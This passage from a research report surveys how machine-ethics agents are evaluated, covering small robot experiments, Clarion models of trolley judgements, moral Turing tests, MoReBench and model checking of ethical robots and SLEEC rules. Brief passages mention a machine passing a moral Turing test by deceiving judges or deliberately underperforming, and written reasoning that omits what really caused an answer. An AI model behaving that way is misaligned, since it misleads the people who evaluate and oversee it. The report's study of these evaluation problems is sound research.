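Builders can reply that they only wanted to show that such an agent is possible. One successful run is enough for that, just as one short flight was enough to show that a powered aeroplane could fly. Tolmeijer and colleagues accept that an informal evaluation may be justified when researchers are mainly developing a theory, or when there is no agreed standard to test against.

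This reply works for claims that something is feasible, such as that a physical robot can combine norms with planning, or that Cogent can express two kinds of moral agent. More runs would add little evidence for either claim.

A demonstration also shows more if people doubted that the thing was possible. Getting several pieces of software to work together on a moving robot is hard, so a single success is informative. But nobody doubted that a computer could calculate a few utilities and choose the highest, so the Soar robot's successful runs show very little.

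The reply doesn't apply to claims about how often an agent behaves well, how it would cope in a real home, whether it is better than another agent, or what caused a success. Augello and colleagues' conclusion about virtue ethics, for example, rests on a comparison of two versions of InfoRob, and such a comparison needs enough people in each group and a suitable measure. Jackson and colleagues' statement that their planner gives a robot "context-sensitive moral cognition" is reasonable if it means that the robot's decision changed with the room, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the robot can handle moral contexts in general.

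### A stronger small experiment

A small team could support more ambitious claims without a large budget. Suppose the builders of a robot like the one in the washroom want to show that it respects people's privacy in office buildings.

They would first ask people who know such buildings, such as cleaners, receptionists and office workers, to describe situations in which someone might want a photograph, without showing them the robot's norms. A separate group would then decide independently whether the robot should take the picture in each case. Situations on which this group disagreed would go into a separate list. Plenty of situations would probably remain, because Tolmeijer and colleagues note that people largely agree about what is right in most everyday situations.

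The team would draw 100 situations at random from the rest, 50 in which the robot should take the picture and 50 in which it should refuse. It needs both kinds because a robot that refuses every request would get a perfect score if tested only on the second kind. Before seeing any of these situations, the builders would finish the program and write down what counts as a failure. Most runs could take place in simulation, using images from many buildings. A few runs on the physical robot would then show whether the simulation was realistic.

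Five versions of the robot would face the same 100 situations. The results below are invented.

| Version | Refuses when it should (of 50) | Takes the picture when it should (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete robot | 46 | 47 |
| Norms switched off | 0 | 49 |
| Norms on, with correct descriptions of the scene supplied by hand | 50 | 48 |
| Short list of the same norms, without the architecture | 45 | 47 |
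| Refuses everything | 50 | 0 |

The norms clearly cause the refusals, because when they are turned off the robot never refuses when it should. The four pictures it wrongly took are due to perception, since it makes none of these mistakes when someone describes the scene correctly. The builders would therefore know to improve its vision software before adding more norms. They should also report that four failures in 50 are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 17 per cent.

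In these results the architecture contributes almost nothing, as the short list of norms does nearly as well. But so far the robot has only had to take a picture or refuse, and an architecture with a planner is supposed to do more than that. The team could add tasks in which the obvious action is forbidden but the robot can reach the same goal in an acceptable way, such as by counting people as they leave a washroom. If the complete robot finds the alternative in 14 of 20 such tasks and the short list produces it in none, the builders have good reason to credit the planner.

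Finally, the team would publish its program, the situations and every failure. Tolmeijer and colleagues found that machine ethics papers rarely include source code, which makes the experiments hard to repeat. Another team could use the published situations to test a robot built on a different architecture. Hajdas recommends this kind of comparison, which none of the nine studies he reviewed attempted.

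## Does agreeing with people show that an agent reasons morally?

In three of the nine studies that Hajdas reviewed, researchers tried to reproduce human moral judgement, including its mistakes. All three groups compared their models with findings about people, a standard they had not written themselves. But this comparison shows only whether a model agrees with people, and a model can do that without considering anything that matters morally.

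### Two rival models of trolley judgements

*Two Models of Moral Judgment* (Bretz and Sun, 2018) presents two models of how people judge trolley cases. Both run on Clarion, an architecture in which motivation is central, described in Ron Sun's *Can A Cognitive Architecture Fundamentally Enhance LLMs?* (2024). One subsystem holds knowledge of how to act, and another holds facts and reasons with them. A motivational subsystem contains drives, such as hunger or the wish to belong, and a metacognitive subsystem regulates the other three. Clarion also separates explicit processes, which are roughly conscious and deliberate, from implicit ones, which are roughly unconscious and intuitive. When a situation activates some of the drives, Clarion selects a goal that would satisfy them, then an action that suits the goal and the situation.

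One of the two models treats moral judgement as a conflict between emotion, which quickly produces a duty-based verdict, and reason, which more slowly calculates a utilitarian one. According to *MoralityGym*'s summary of the research behind this idea, a personal dilemma, such as whether to push someone off a bridge, provokes strong emotion and a duty-based answer. An impersonal one, such as whether to flip a switch, is more likely to lead to controlled thinking and a utilitarian answer.

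In the motivation model, by contrast, implicit and explicit processes work together on every dilemma, and a person's motives influence the result. For example, the bridge case might activate both a drive to avoid hurting the man and a drive to help the five workers. Someone with an unusually strong drive to help would then find pushing him more acceptable, even if they felt as much emotion as anyone else and did the same arithmetic.

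Both models rate how permissible an action is and produce simulated reaction times. Hajdas reports that the conflict model reproduced part of the human pattern but failed on the impersonal dilemmas, while the motivation model captured all the major aspects of the data. Bretz and Sun concluded that motivation may explain moral judgement better than a simple conflict between emotion and reason.

Greene, Cushman and colleagues (2009), in *Pushing Moral Buttons*, collected ratings of this kind, probably including some that the Clarion models had to match. They wanted to know why pushing someone seems worse than flipping a switch. In one experiment, each participant judged one of four ways to get a man off the bridge and into the trolley's path. The rescuer either pushed him by hand, pushed him with a pole, opened a trapdoor with a switch while standing next to him, or opened it from a distance.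 Neither distance nor touch significantly affected the ratings, but people found the pole less acceptable than the nearby switch (d = 0.40). Greene and colleagues attribute this to "personal force", which is present when the rescuer's own muscles produce the force that hits the victim.

In another experiment, personal force lowered the ratings only if the rescuer used it intentionally. People disapproved more when he had to push a man out of the way to reach a switch than when he knocked the man off the bridge as a side effect of running to the switch.

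### Why a good fit is weak evidence for a mechanism

A free parameter is a number that the modeller can adjust to make a model's output match the data. A Clarion model can have many, such as how strongly a situation activates each drive. Hajdas does not report how many Bretz and Sun adjusted, but the number matters because each of the two experiments above produced only four average ratings. If a modeller set the strength of two drives separately for each dilemma, they would have eight numbers to adjust to match four averages, and the model could fit almost any set of ratings.

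Real ratings show how easy this is. Greene and colleagues reanalysed earlier judgements of 19 dilemmas on a scale where 1 meant forbidden, 4 permissible and 7 obligatory. Let M be 1 if the harm is a means to the rescue and 0 if it is a side effect. Let F be 1 if the rescuer uses personal force and 0 if not. The following formula has four free parameters:

rating = 4.25 − 0.67M + 0.28F − 0.94MF

A simpler formula has two, and it lowers the rating only when the harm is a means and involves personal force:

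rating = 4.12 − 1.20MF

| Kind of harm | People's average | Four-parameter formula | Two-parameter formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side effect, no personal force | 4.25 | 4.25 | 4.12 |
| Means, no personal force | 3.58 | 3.58 | 4.12 |
| Side effect, personal force | 4.53 | 4.53 | 4.12 |
| Means, personal force | 2.92 | 2.92 | 2.92 |

The four-parameter formula fits perfectly, but this is no evidence about how people judge, because it could fit any four averages. If people had considered pushing obligatory and everything else forbidden, it would have fitted just as well with different parameter values. The two-parameter formula could have failed badly, because it implies that three of the averages are equal. It is off by 0.54 points for harm used as a means but without personal force, which suggests that intention matters somewhat even when nobody pushes.

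A model with more free parameters usually fits better even if its mechanism is wrong, so the motivation model's success is stronger evidence for its mechanism if it had no more of them than the conflict model. The comparison is still useful because both models run on the same architecture, and the conflict model's failure shows that the data could count against a theory. Matching both ratings and reaction times is also harder than matching ratings alone.

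Predicting new data would be a stronger test. Greene and colleagues also asked people about an overloaded speedboat, in which a rescuer can save five swimmers only by getting rid of a passenger who can't swim. On the seven-point scale, pushing him out by hand scored 2.28, pushing him with an oar scored 2.33, and accelerating so that he tumbled out scored 3.3. Bretz and Sun could fit both models to the bridge cases and then, without changing any parameters, see which came closer to these three ratings. A model that had only been tuned to the bridge cases would probably do badly.

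Even the best-fitting theory available may be incomplete. In *Solving the Trolley Problem* (2016), Joshua Greene writes that he knows of no theory that fits the data better than intention combined with personal force. But he adds that it can't explain why people judge turning the trolley onto a looped track, where a person's body will stop it, differently from dropping someone through a trapdoor to stop it. In both cases, the victim's death is a means and nobody pushes. Researchers also lack a framework for what makes one computational model better than another, as Heijnen, Sleutels and de Kleijn note of their own field in *Model Virtues in Computational Cognitive Neuroscience*.

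Averages also leave out most of the variation between people. In the experiment about running to the switch, the interaction between intention and personal force accounted for about 2 per cent of the variation in ratings that other factors left unexplained. A model could reproduce all four averages and still predict individual people's answers poorly.

People's ratings may depend on something the model leaves out. Greene and colleagues found that participants rated the rescue lower if they expected it to turn out worse in real life than in the story. A modeller who didn't know this might explain all of people's reluctance to push as an aversion to harm, although part of it was doubt that a man's body could stop a trolley.

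Even a model that reaches its judgements the way people do might not reason well about morality. An accurate model of human judgement has to give weight to whether a killer's muscles or gravity supplied the force, but few people would argue that this matters morally.

### eBICA and MONE: social rank and stolen apples

The other two models of human judgement that Hajdas reviewed deal with simpler choices. Samsonovich's eBICA, an architecture that includes emotions, controls agents that can hit, greet, ignore or yield to one another. Moral schemas represent what is normal in a relationship and can override an action that an emotion favours. Samsonovich compared groups of only virtual agents with groups that also included humans, and concluded that eBICA can reproduce human-like behaviour such as maintaining a social hierarchy. Hajdas found no specific performance figures to support this, and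 a group can maintain a hierarchy without treating anyone fairly.

Plebe's MONE imitates the brain areas thought to produce moral behaviour. It sees and tastes objects, and it learns from the consequences of its actions whether to eat an apple that belongs to someone else. Plebe counted these thefts over three successive simulations, in which he also introduced factors such as hunger. MONE was the only system in the review that changed its moral norms with experience. Plebe concluded that moral reasoning needs an intact amygdala, a part of the brain involved in emotion, which agrees with findings about people. However, a model will fail without any part its designer made essential, so evidence that real brains work the same way has to come from studies of brains.

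### The moral Turing test

Researchers can also compare machines with people by asking judges to tell them apart. Alan Turing proposed this in 1950 to approach the question of whether machines can think. *Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent* (Allen, Varner and Zinser, 2000) considers a version limited to conversations about morality. A machine passes this moral Turing test if the people questioning it do no better than chance at telling it from a human.

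The test favours agents that talk well. A robot that rescued people from rivers but couldn't discuss its reasons would fail, though a utilitarian might consider it an excellent moral agent. So Allen, Varner and Zinser also described a comparative test based on actions. Judges read pairs of descriptions, one of a human's action and one of the machine's, with no clues about which is which, and decide which agent behaved less morally. The machine passes if the judges don't choose it more often than the human. A machine could pass this version by behaving better than people, whereas in the conversational test unusually good answers might give it away. But Allen and his colleagues worried that doing no worse than humans was too low a standard.

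Arnold and Scheutz (2016) objected to using imitation as a standard at all in *Against the Moral Turing Test*. A machine could pass such a test by deceiving its judges, or by giving acceptable answers based on poor reasoning. It could also pass while performing below its ability. For example, a care robot that can watch ten patients at once might pass by doing as well as a nurse who can watch three. Arnold and Scheutz wanted developers to verify a system's design instead, so that its reasoning is transparent and reliably indicates how it will act.

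Aharoni and colleagues (2024) ran a modified moral Turing test on GPT-4, then a leading language model. A representative sample of 299 US adults read pairs of short moral evaluations, one written by a human and one by GPT-4. Before the participants knew that a computer had written any of them, they rated GPT-4's higher on almost every measure, including how virtuous, intelligent and trustworthy the author seemed. When later asked to guess which evaluations came from a computer, they did significantly better than chance.

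GPT-4 met the comparative standard but not the standard of being indistinguishable from a human. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that it may have failed the second partly because its answers seemed better than a human's. The ratings show that people may well accept a language model's moral advice, but they are weak evidence about its reasoning, because fluent writing could also raise the ratings. Participants also judged what GPT-4 wrote about other people's behaviour, whereas Allen, Varner and Zinser's comparative test concerned the machine's own actions.

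### Does the agent still help when helping costs more?

A person can do the right thing for a bad reason. *Doing the right thing for the right reason* (Mao, Reinecke and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who volunteers at a charity to impress a date who works there. Asking the volunteer about their motives may not help, because they might lie or not know. A better test is to send the date to work elsewhere, or make the shifts longer, and see whether the volunteer still comes.

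Researchers use similar methods with animals. They may require a rat to press a lever twice for a reward, then four times, then eight, and so on, until it gives up. The point at which it stops indicates how much it wants the reward. Mao and colleagues adapted this idea to compare the motives of artificial agents, or of agents and people. For one agent to count as acting more morally than another, it has to meet two conditions:

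1. Rising costs discourage it less from morally relevant behaviour.
2. It still responds sensibly to costs when the behaviour is morally neutral.

The second condition excludes agents that disregard effort and hardship whatever the goal. If an agent would cross a desert to help someone but would also cross it to pick up a pebble, its willingness to help is not evidence that it cares about anyone.

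In the simulated world, a tall agent and a short one collect red and yellow fruit. The tall agent can reach every fruit and digest both kinds, but it can't tell the colours apart. The short one can digest only yellow fruit and can't reach fruit on trees. It doesn't know which plants are too tall for it, and even on shrubs only 30 per cent of its attempts to pick fruit succeed. Mao and colleagues count an event as help if the short agent tries and fails to pick a yellow fruit, the tall agent picks and drops it, and the short agent then eats it.

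The researchers varied how much the tall agent gave up by helping. They placed a desert between the yellow fruit and the red, and the tall agent couldn't eat while crossing it, so a wider desert meant going longer without food. The desert's width ranged from 0 to 20. The researchers left some widths out of training, including some extreme ones, to test how the agents would adapt to widths they hadn't met before. The agents learned by reinforcement and had no separate moral module. Some received rewards that depended partly on how well the other agent did, while others had more self-interested rewards.

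The agents whose rewards took more account of others were less sensitive to increases in how much they had to give up to help. The agents differed only on the first of the two conditions. Measuring this sensitivity is a better test than checking whether an agent helps once, because an agent may give up almost nothing in a single act of help.

The result is less surprising if one considers how the designers create concern for others. In a simplified version, the tall agent's reward is

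reward = own fruit + w × the other agent's fruit

where w is the weight it gives to the other agent. Suppose one act of help gives the short agent one fruit and costs the tall agent 0.1 fruit for each unit of desert. If w is 0.5, helping pays up to a width of 5, and if w is 1.5, it pays up to 15. The test recovers a weight that the designers chose. That is useful for checking whether training has produced the intended motive, and it would be more useful still for an agent whose motives nobody knows.

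Persistence alone doesn't show an agent's goal. An agent rewarded whenever a yellow fruit vanished might cross the same desert, and it might also make sensible trade-offs in everything else. To distinguish it from an agent that helps because the other needs food, researchers could make the short agent too full to benefit from more fruit. The helper should then stop, while the agent rewarded for vanishing fruit would continue if anything else would eat it.

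An agent can also give too little weight to the downsides of helping. Dargasz's bridge agent kept hurrying to rescues even when this meant pushing other people into the water. A good agent should be willing to sacrifice quite a lot before it gives up on someone in danger, but it should be much more reluctant to make others worse off.

### Testing moral competence

Moral competence means basing verdicts on the relevant considerations, while moral performance means only giving acceptable verdicts. Haas and colleagues used this distinction in a roadmap for evaluating language models, published in *Nature* in February 2026. According to Zhu and Lazar's summary in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026), Haas and colleagues argue that current evaluations show performance at most, which doesn't justify deeper confidence in a model's moral reasoning.

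Haas and colleagues set out three problems. The facsimile problem is that a model may imitate moral reasoning from its training text. Trolley cases are especially vulnerable to this because people have written about them for decades. Moral multidimensionality means that a good decision depends on many considerations, some of them not moral, and their importance changes with the situation. Moral pluralism means that reasonable people and cultures disagree, so a system used around the world can't simply be marked against one group's answers.

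Researchers can test for imitation by using unfamiliar cases that resemble a well-known wrong only on the surface. For example, a man cuts the lock off a bicycle outside a station at night and rides away, but the bicycle is his own and he has lost the key. A model that has learned only what descriptions of theft look like might condemn him. Researchers can also change one detail at a time to examine how a model handles several considerations. If the bicycle belongs to his sister, the model's judgement should depend on whether she asked him to fetch it, but not on the bicycle's colour.

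*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov et al., 2025) tested whether language models can find the relevant details for themselves. It scored five abilities: identifying the morally relevant features, judging their importance, giving moral reasons for them, reaching a coherent verdict, and recognising when more information is needed. It compared six leading models with ordinary people and professional philosophers. On standard short scenarios, the models generally did better than the ordinary people. But when the scenarios buried the relevant features among irrelevant details, several models did significantly worse than people.

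This reversal suggests that standard scenarios leave models less moral reasoning to do, as Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar had also warned in their survey of such tests. Shaw and colleagues, whom Zhu and Lazar cite, found that incidental emotional context could shift models' moral judgements by more than 30 per cent, even in scenarios with little ambiguity. A test of agreement would not reveal this weakness in a model that gave good verdicts on the original cases.

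### MoReBench: marking the reasoning

Chiu and colleagues created *MOREBENCH* (2025), a benchmark that scores how a language model reasons about a dilemma instead of which option it chooses. In 58.6 per cent of its 1,000 scenarios the model advises a person, for instance on whether to eat a friend's unappealing meal, and in the rest it acts on its own. In one of these, a research agent could get scarce medicine to sick children by bending the reporting rules.

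The team recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy to write 23,018 marking criteria, about 23 for each scenario. Each criterion covers one point, such as whether the answer considers a particular person's interests, and has a weight from −3 to 3. A negative weight marks something a good answer should avoid. A second expert reviewed the criteria for each scenario.

An answer gets a perfect score if it meets every positive criterion and avoids everything the negative ones describe. Suppose a scenario has three criteria, weighted 3, 2 and −3. An answer that meets the first, misses the second and avoids the harmful advice in the third gets 6 of the 8 available points, or 75 per cent. Because longer answers have more chances to meet criteria, the benchmark also has a version that lowers the scores of long answers.

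A language model, GPT-oss-120b, marks the answers. Chiu and colleagues compared its marking with that of human experts on 100 scenarios. Its accuracy score, which counts both kinds of marking error, was 76 out of 100 for the group of answers it marked least accurately. The best alternative scored 77 but cost about 80 times as much. The marking is therefore reasonable on average but unreliable for any single criterion.

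The benchmark is meant to accept good reasoning for either side of a dilemma. To check this, Chiu and colleagues asked experts to write high-quality arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 cases. The two sets scored 0.53 and 0.55, which is not a significant difference. A benchmark based on verdicts would have marked one set wrong. The scores also show that even a philosopher's best argument of about 500 words can fall well short of a perfect score of 1.

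*MOREBENCH* reports that neither a model's size nor its scores on mathematics, programming and science tests predicted how well it reasoned about morality. In a separate set of 150 examples, models had to reason within one of five moral theories. They favoured some theories, particularly Bentham's utilitarianism and Kant's ethics. The models tested, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, date from 2025, so these results may not apply to their successors.

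Chiu and colleagues grade both the models' answers and the reasoning the models write before answering. For commercial models, they usually grade a summary of that reasoning. The experiments with planted hints showed that the reasoning, whether full or summarized, may omit what caused the answer. A high score is therefore evidence that a model can produce good moral reasoning, but not that it uses that reasoning to decide.

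### Are language models bad at moral reasoning?

Zhu and Lazar argue that models get modest scores on this benchmark largely because of how it tests them. The philosophers had to list everything a good answer should consider, while the models had to write an answer. A good answer doesn't include every relevant point. Someone advising a friend about an unappealing meal might mention honesty and kindness but leave out food waste, though they could have named it if asked.

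So Zhu and Lazar had models do the philosophers' task, writing marking criteria for 100 of the scenarios. The same automated judge then checked how fully the models' lists covered the human ones.

| Model | Share of human criteria covered by its own list | Score for its ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |
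| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

The models also listed points that the philosophers had left out. In 100 cases, across 11 models, Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 criteria that appeared only in a model's list and 2,542 that appeared only in the philosophers' list. They found that 44 per cent of the philosophers' lists broke the benchmark's own rule that criteria should be general. After they rewrote those lists to follow the rule, the models' scores rose by 18.4 points on average.

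These results make it much less plausible that the models failed because they didn't know which considerations mattered, but they don't show that the models can weigh those considerations well. LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small model, covered more of the human criteria than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its ordinary answers scored far lower. Either moral knowledge is common even in small models, or a long list easily covers other people's points. Zhu and Lazar say that writing criteria demonstrates knowledge, while answering a dilemma also requires organising that knowledge into a sound argument.

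The count of unique criteria may also be biased, because GPT-5.4 helped decide which criteria were unique and its own lists scored highest, with 4.4 unique criteria for every unique human one. A criterion counted only if it also passed a separate comparison of the wording, which limits any bias, but human judges would be more convincing. More criteria are not always better, since a person who raises many considerations may not know which ones should settle the matter.

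### Running these tests on an agent with a cognitive architecture

Most of these tests could be adapted to the agents in this report, though some would lose part of their point.

| Test | What would have to change |
|---|---|
| Matching people's ratings | An agent that only permits or forbids actions would need graded ratings, or researchers would compare yes-or-no verdicts |
| Comparative moral Turing test | Humans would have to face the same situations as the agent, and someone would have to describe both in the same style |
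| Rising cost of helping | The agent would need a task of its own to give up, and a morally neutral task for comparison |
| Irrelevant details | The agent would have to find the relevant facts in images or ordinary language |
| MoReBench | Software would have to turn the scenarios into facts the agent can use, and its trace into text |

The cost-of-helping test is probably the easiest to run. Someone could ask a version of the Soar home robot for a glass of water while it is cleaning, and its builders could move the kitchen farther away in each trial. They would then repeat the test with a morally unimportant request, such as fetching a cushion for an empty chair. The agent's utility calculation would need to include costs, because otherwise it would walk any distance for either request. An agent with a strict rule to help would also walk any distance, but its builders could learn that by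 reading the rule.

An agent that receives ready-made facts would pass the irrelevant-details test too easily. If its working memory has no place for the colour of a bicycle, the colour can't influence it. The test is informative only if the agent has to process the whole scene.

The same difficulty affects *MOREBENCH*. Its scenarios average 195 words, and an agent built on Soar or ACT-R can't use them until a person or a language model turns them into facts. About 39 per cent of the criteria concern identifying the relevant considerations, so whoever did the conversion would be responsible for much of the agent's score. A smaller set of criteria written for one kind of task would be fairer. For a robot that takes photographs, the criteria might include noticing that someone is undressed, checking whether they have agreed to the picture, and giving an injured person's request for a medical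 photograph more weight than the usual rule for the room.

Researchers could then mark the robot's trace directly, without first having the robot write an essay. They could also check that the trace is faithful by deleting a fact it lists, such as the person's consent, from working memory. If the robot still takes the same pictures, it should get no credit for having considered consent.

Zhu and Lazar's method would be even simpler. Researchers could compare the conditions in a robot's moral rules with a list experts wrote for the same task, much as an auditor could check the washroom robot's norms for missing rooms.

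## Can mathematical proof do what experiments cannot?

Even a carefully tested robot may fail in a situation that nobody tried. Model checking, a technique from software engineering, covers every situation that can arise in a simplified model of the robot and its world. Engineers describe the robot and its surroundings as a finite set of states and the steps between them, and specify a property that should always hold. A program called a model checker then follows every possible step from the initial state and checks the property in each state it reaches. If the property fails, the program returns a counterexample, which is the sequence of steps that led to the failure. If it never fails, the engineers have a proof that the property holds throughout the model.

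### A robot with six states

In an invented example, a simplified washroom robot is either in the corridor or in the washroom. In each place it is idle, has agreed to take a photograph, or is taking one, which makes six states. The norm is

□ ¬(in washroom ∧ taking a photograph)

where □ means "always", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". The programmer has made the robot consult this norm whenever someone asks for a photograph, so it agrees in the corridor and refuses in the washroom.

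| State | Possible next states |
|---|---|
| 1. Corridor, idle | 2 (someone asks for a photograph) or 4 (it enters the washroom) |
| 2. Corridor, has agreed | 3 (it takes the picture) or 5 (it enters the washroom first) |
| 3. Corridor, taking a photograph | 1 |
| 4. Washroom, idle | 1 (it leaves) |
| 5. Washroom, has agreed | 2 (it goes back) or 6 (it takes the picture) |
| 6. Washroom, taking a photograph | 4 |

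From state 1 the checker reaches states 2 and 4, then 3 and 5, and finally 6, which violates the norm. In the counterexample (states 1, 2, 5, 6), the robot agrees to a request for a photograph while in the corridor, then enters the washroom and takes the photograph there. A tester who asked for one photograph in each place, and waited for the result each time, would have seen the robot behave correctly both times.

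The programmer can fix this by having the robot check the norm again just before it takes a picture. In state 5, the robot then drops the request and moves to state 4 instead of state 6. The checker can now reach only five states, and the norm holds in all of them.

### Proofs about ethical agents

Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and their colleagues have used model checking on ethical agents for more than a decade. They mostly study agents programmed in terms of beliefs, desires (long-term goals) and intentions (the goals the agent is pursuing now). Their model checker, AJPF, can check properties such as "the agent never believes that it has hit someone". For agents written in one programming language of this kind, it checks the same code that the agents will later run, according to *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026).

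In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) rebuilt Winfield's consequence engine, the simulator that a robot uses to predict whether people will fall into a hole. Their model was a five-by-five grid with a hole in the centre, a robot and two humans. At each step the robot could move to any square, and each human had a 50 per cent chance of moving towards the hole.

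They proved that the robot always reached its goal, but could not prove that the humans never fell into the hole, because it sometimes lay between the robot and the person in danger. They did prove a narrower result: if the robot believes that a person is in danger and that it has a safe path to them, it never comes to believe that this person has fallen in.

A second program calculated probabilities for the same model. One human never fell in, while the other did in 71.9 per cent of cases. The robot in the model therefore always saved at least one person, but Winfield's physical robot had done so in only about 58 per cent of its runs with two stand-ins for humans, so the model was a poor guide to how often the real robot would succeed. Dennis and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to their crude grid, where the robot could get anywhere in a single step.

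Checking the consequence engine without the grid gave a more useful result. The checker gave the engine four possible actions, each with any combination of four bad outcomes, such as a collision or a human in the hole. That makes (2⁴)⁴ = 65,536 combinations. In all of them, the engine selected an action predicted to leave a human in the hole only if every other action was predicted to do the same. This result depends on the engine's predictions but not on how people move.

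In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (2016), Dennis, Fisher and colleagues proved a similar property for an agent that chooses between plans. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) explains that a separate planner supplies the plans and marks each with the ethical principles it affects. The agent selects a plan that violates a principle only if every other plan is worse.

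One example is an uncrewed aircraft that has to make an emergency landing. Its principles, from most to least serious, are to avoid harming people, harming animals, damaging itself and damaging property. It may be able to land in an empty field, on an empty road, in a field with power lines or in a field with people in it. The checker went through the possible combinations of these options and confirmed, for instance, that the aircraft lands on the road only if no empty field is available. In the model, landing on the road or among power lines violates only the principle about property, so the policy ranks the two equally. But when landing among power lines, the aircraft might also hit other aircraft on the ground and harm anyone inside them. A proof that the agent follows its policy would not show that the policy overlooks this risk.

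### What it costs to add a third option

Bremner, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, checked the reasoning of a physical robot. They used two small humanoid robots, one of which stood in for a human. If the stand-in walked towards a dangerous object, the other robot could block its path. It ranked its options by Asimov's laws. The researchers chose these laws because they are simple and well known, not because they thought the laws adequate.

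The proofs establish three properties, one for each law. The robot selects an option that puts the human in significant danger only if the alternative puts the human in greater danger. It strays further from a goal a human has set only if the alternative is worse for the human's safety. It puts itself in more danger only if the alternative is worse for the human's safety or for the human's order.

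| Options the robot compares | Assumptions | States in the model | Time for each property |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | 1,192 | 43 to 52 seconds |
| 3 | None | Not known | Stopped after a week |
| 3 | Comparisons are consistent | 1,708,076 | 64 to 76 hours |

With three options and no assumptions, the checker also explores impossible cases, such as option A being safer than B, B safer than C, and C safer than A. Excluding these made the proof feasible, but the model still had over 1,400 times as many states as the two-option model. Bremner and colleagues point out that assumptions about the surroundings are not guaranteed to hold, although these are easy to justify. They suggest that a monitor could check for violations while the robot is running.

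In one of the physical trials, the robot compared five options: two objects it could walk to and three places where it could intercept the human. The largest proof covered three options. Bremner and colleagues consider that sufficient because the ethical layer adds three options when the original ones are too dangerous. Such a simple ranking is perhaps unlikely to contain a mistake that appears only with four or five options, but the model checker did not rule it out.

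### What a proof covers

A proof covers the model, not the sensors or the world. If the washroom robot mistakes the washroom for the corridor and takes a photograph, the model is in state 3, a photograph in the corridor, and the norm still holds. Bremner and colleagues write that in an unpredictable world "we cannot show that an agent always does the right thing". They claim only to be able to show that it acts for the right reasons, given what it believes. In their own trials, the robot's simulator predicted movement times inaccurately, so the robot reached the human from the side instead of from the front. It still intercepted the human, although the proof did not guarantee this.

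A proof that a program follows its rules also can't show that the rules are right. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe a smart home they had programmed with the principle of double effect. This principle, from Catholic theology, permits an action with good and bad effects only if the good outweighs the bad and the agent neither intends the bad effects nor uses them as a means to the good ones. The designers gave people's safety a value of 10 and having the lights on a value of −1, because lights use electricity.

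When a fire broke out at night, the house would not evacuate its occupants. Turning on the lights and getting everyone out would have had a total value of 9. But people needed the lights to find their way out, so having the lights on, which was slightly bad, was a means to the good effect, and the principle forbade it. Dennis and Fisher doubt that the usual safeguard, asking the people affected to approve the values, would have caught this, since each entry in the model looked sensible. The developers could not agree on a solution at the time. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating electricity use as a further effect of having the lights on, which would make it a side effect of the rescue instead of a means.

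Model checking can help find such mistakes if someone thinks of a particular scenario and writes down what the agent should do in it. For example, Dennis and Fisher tried to verify that the house always evacuates in a fire, whether it is day or night. This is closer to validation than to verification, because a failure shows that the rules themselves need to change.

Defenders of proof can reply that it rules out failure in every modelled case, whereas a small failure rate remains possible even after thousands of successful test runs. Bremner and colleagues call model checking "a kind of exhaustive testing". The model's incompleteness is not a good reason to reject this view, since a laboratory test also leaves out most of the world. A proof also narrows the search for the fault after an accident. If the decision part provably follows its rules, engineers can look at the sensors, the predictions,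 the assumptions or the rules.

### SLEEC: checking the rules against each other

The smart home's designers discovered by accident that their rules had an unwanted result. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, propose a way to look for such results before anyone builds the agent. Their framework is called SLEEC, after the five adjectives in the title, and Townsend and colleagues introduced SLEEC rules in 2022. Calinescu presented the framework at a tutorial in Manchester on 2 November 2026. He gave a keynote the next day at the accompanying workshop on formal ethical agents and robots, according to Scallan (2026), in *Don’t fear, the machine ethicists are here*.

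Developers first list what the agent can perceive and do. With ethicists, lawyers, users and others, they then turn broad principles into rules about these capabilities. For example, respect for autonomy might become a requirement to ask for the user's agreement. A rule has a trigger, a response and often a time limit, and it can have exceptions that begin with "unless". Two rules for a robot that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments are, in simplified form:

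- Smoke rule: when the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within 2 minutes.
- Fall rule: when the person is on the floor, call emergency support within 4 minutes, unless they do not agree, in which case do not call for 4 minutes.

Each rule seems reasonable, but a model checker finds a conflict between them. Suppose the user falls at noon and refuses help, so the fall rule forbids a call until 12:04. At 12:01 the smoke alarm sounds, and the smoke rule requires a call by 12:03, so no robot could obey both rules.

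Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban to one minute. This removes the conflict, but it also weakens the user's refusal by allowing the call after a minute even when there is no fire. An exception for fires would protect the refusal better. The checker can show that two rules conflict, but people have to decide which one should take priority.

Another tool examines all the rules together and compares them with the robot's purpose. It finds that the fall rule never lets the robot call for help when someone is unconscious, because that person can't agree to the call. The revised rule bans the call only if the person is responsive and does not agree. The robot therefore needs a new way to check whether the person is responsive, such as asking "Are you okay?" and recognising whether anyone answers. The tool could find this mistake only because someone had specified that helping an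 unresponsive person was part of the robot's purpose.

Researchers have also studied other faults in the rules and other ways to use them. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes rules that cause another rule to be violated whenever they apply. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2023), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, translated SLEEC rules into classical logic so that existing reasoning software could use them. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) is about enforcing the rules while the system runs, as the guard in GRACE does.

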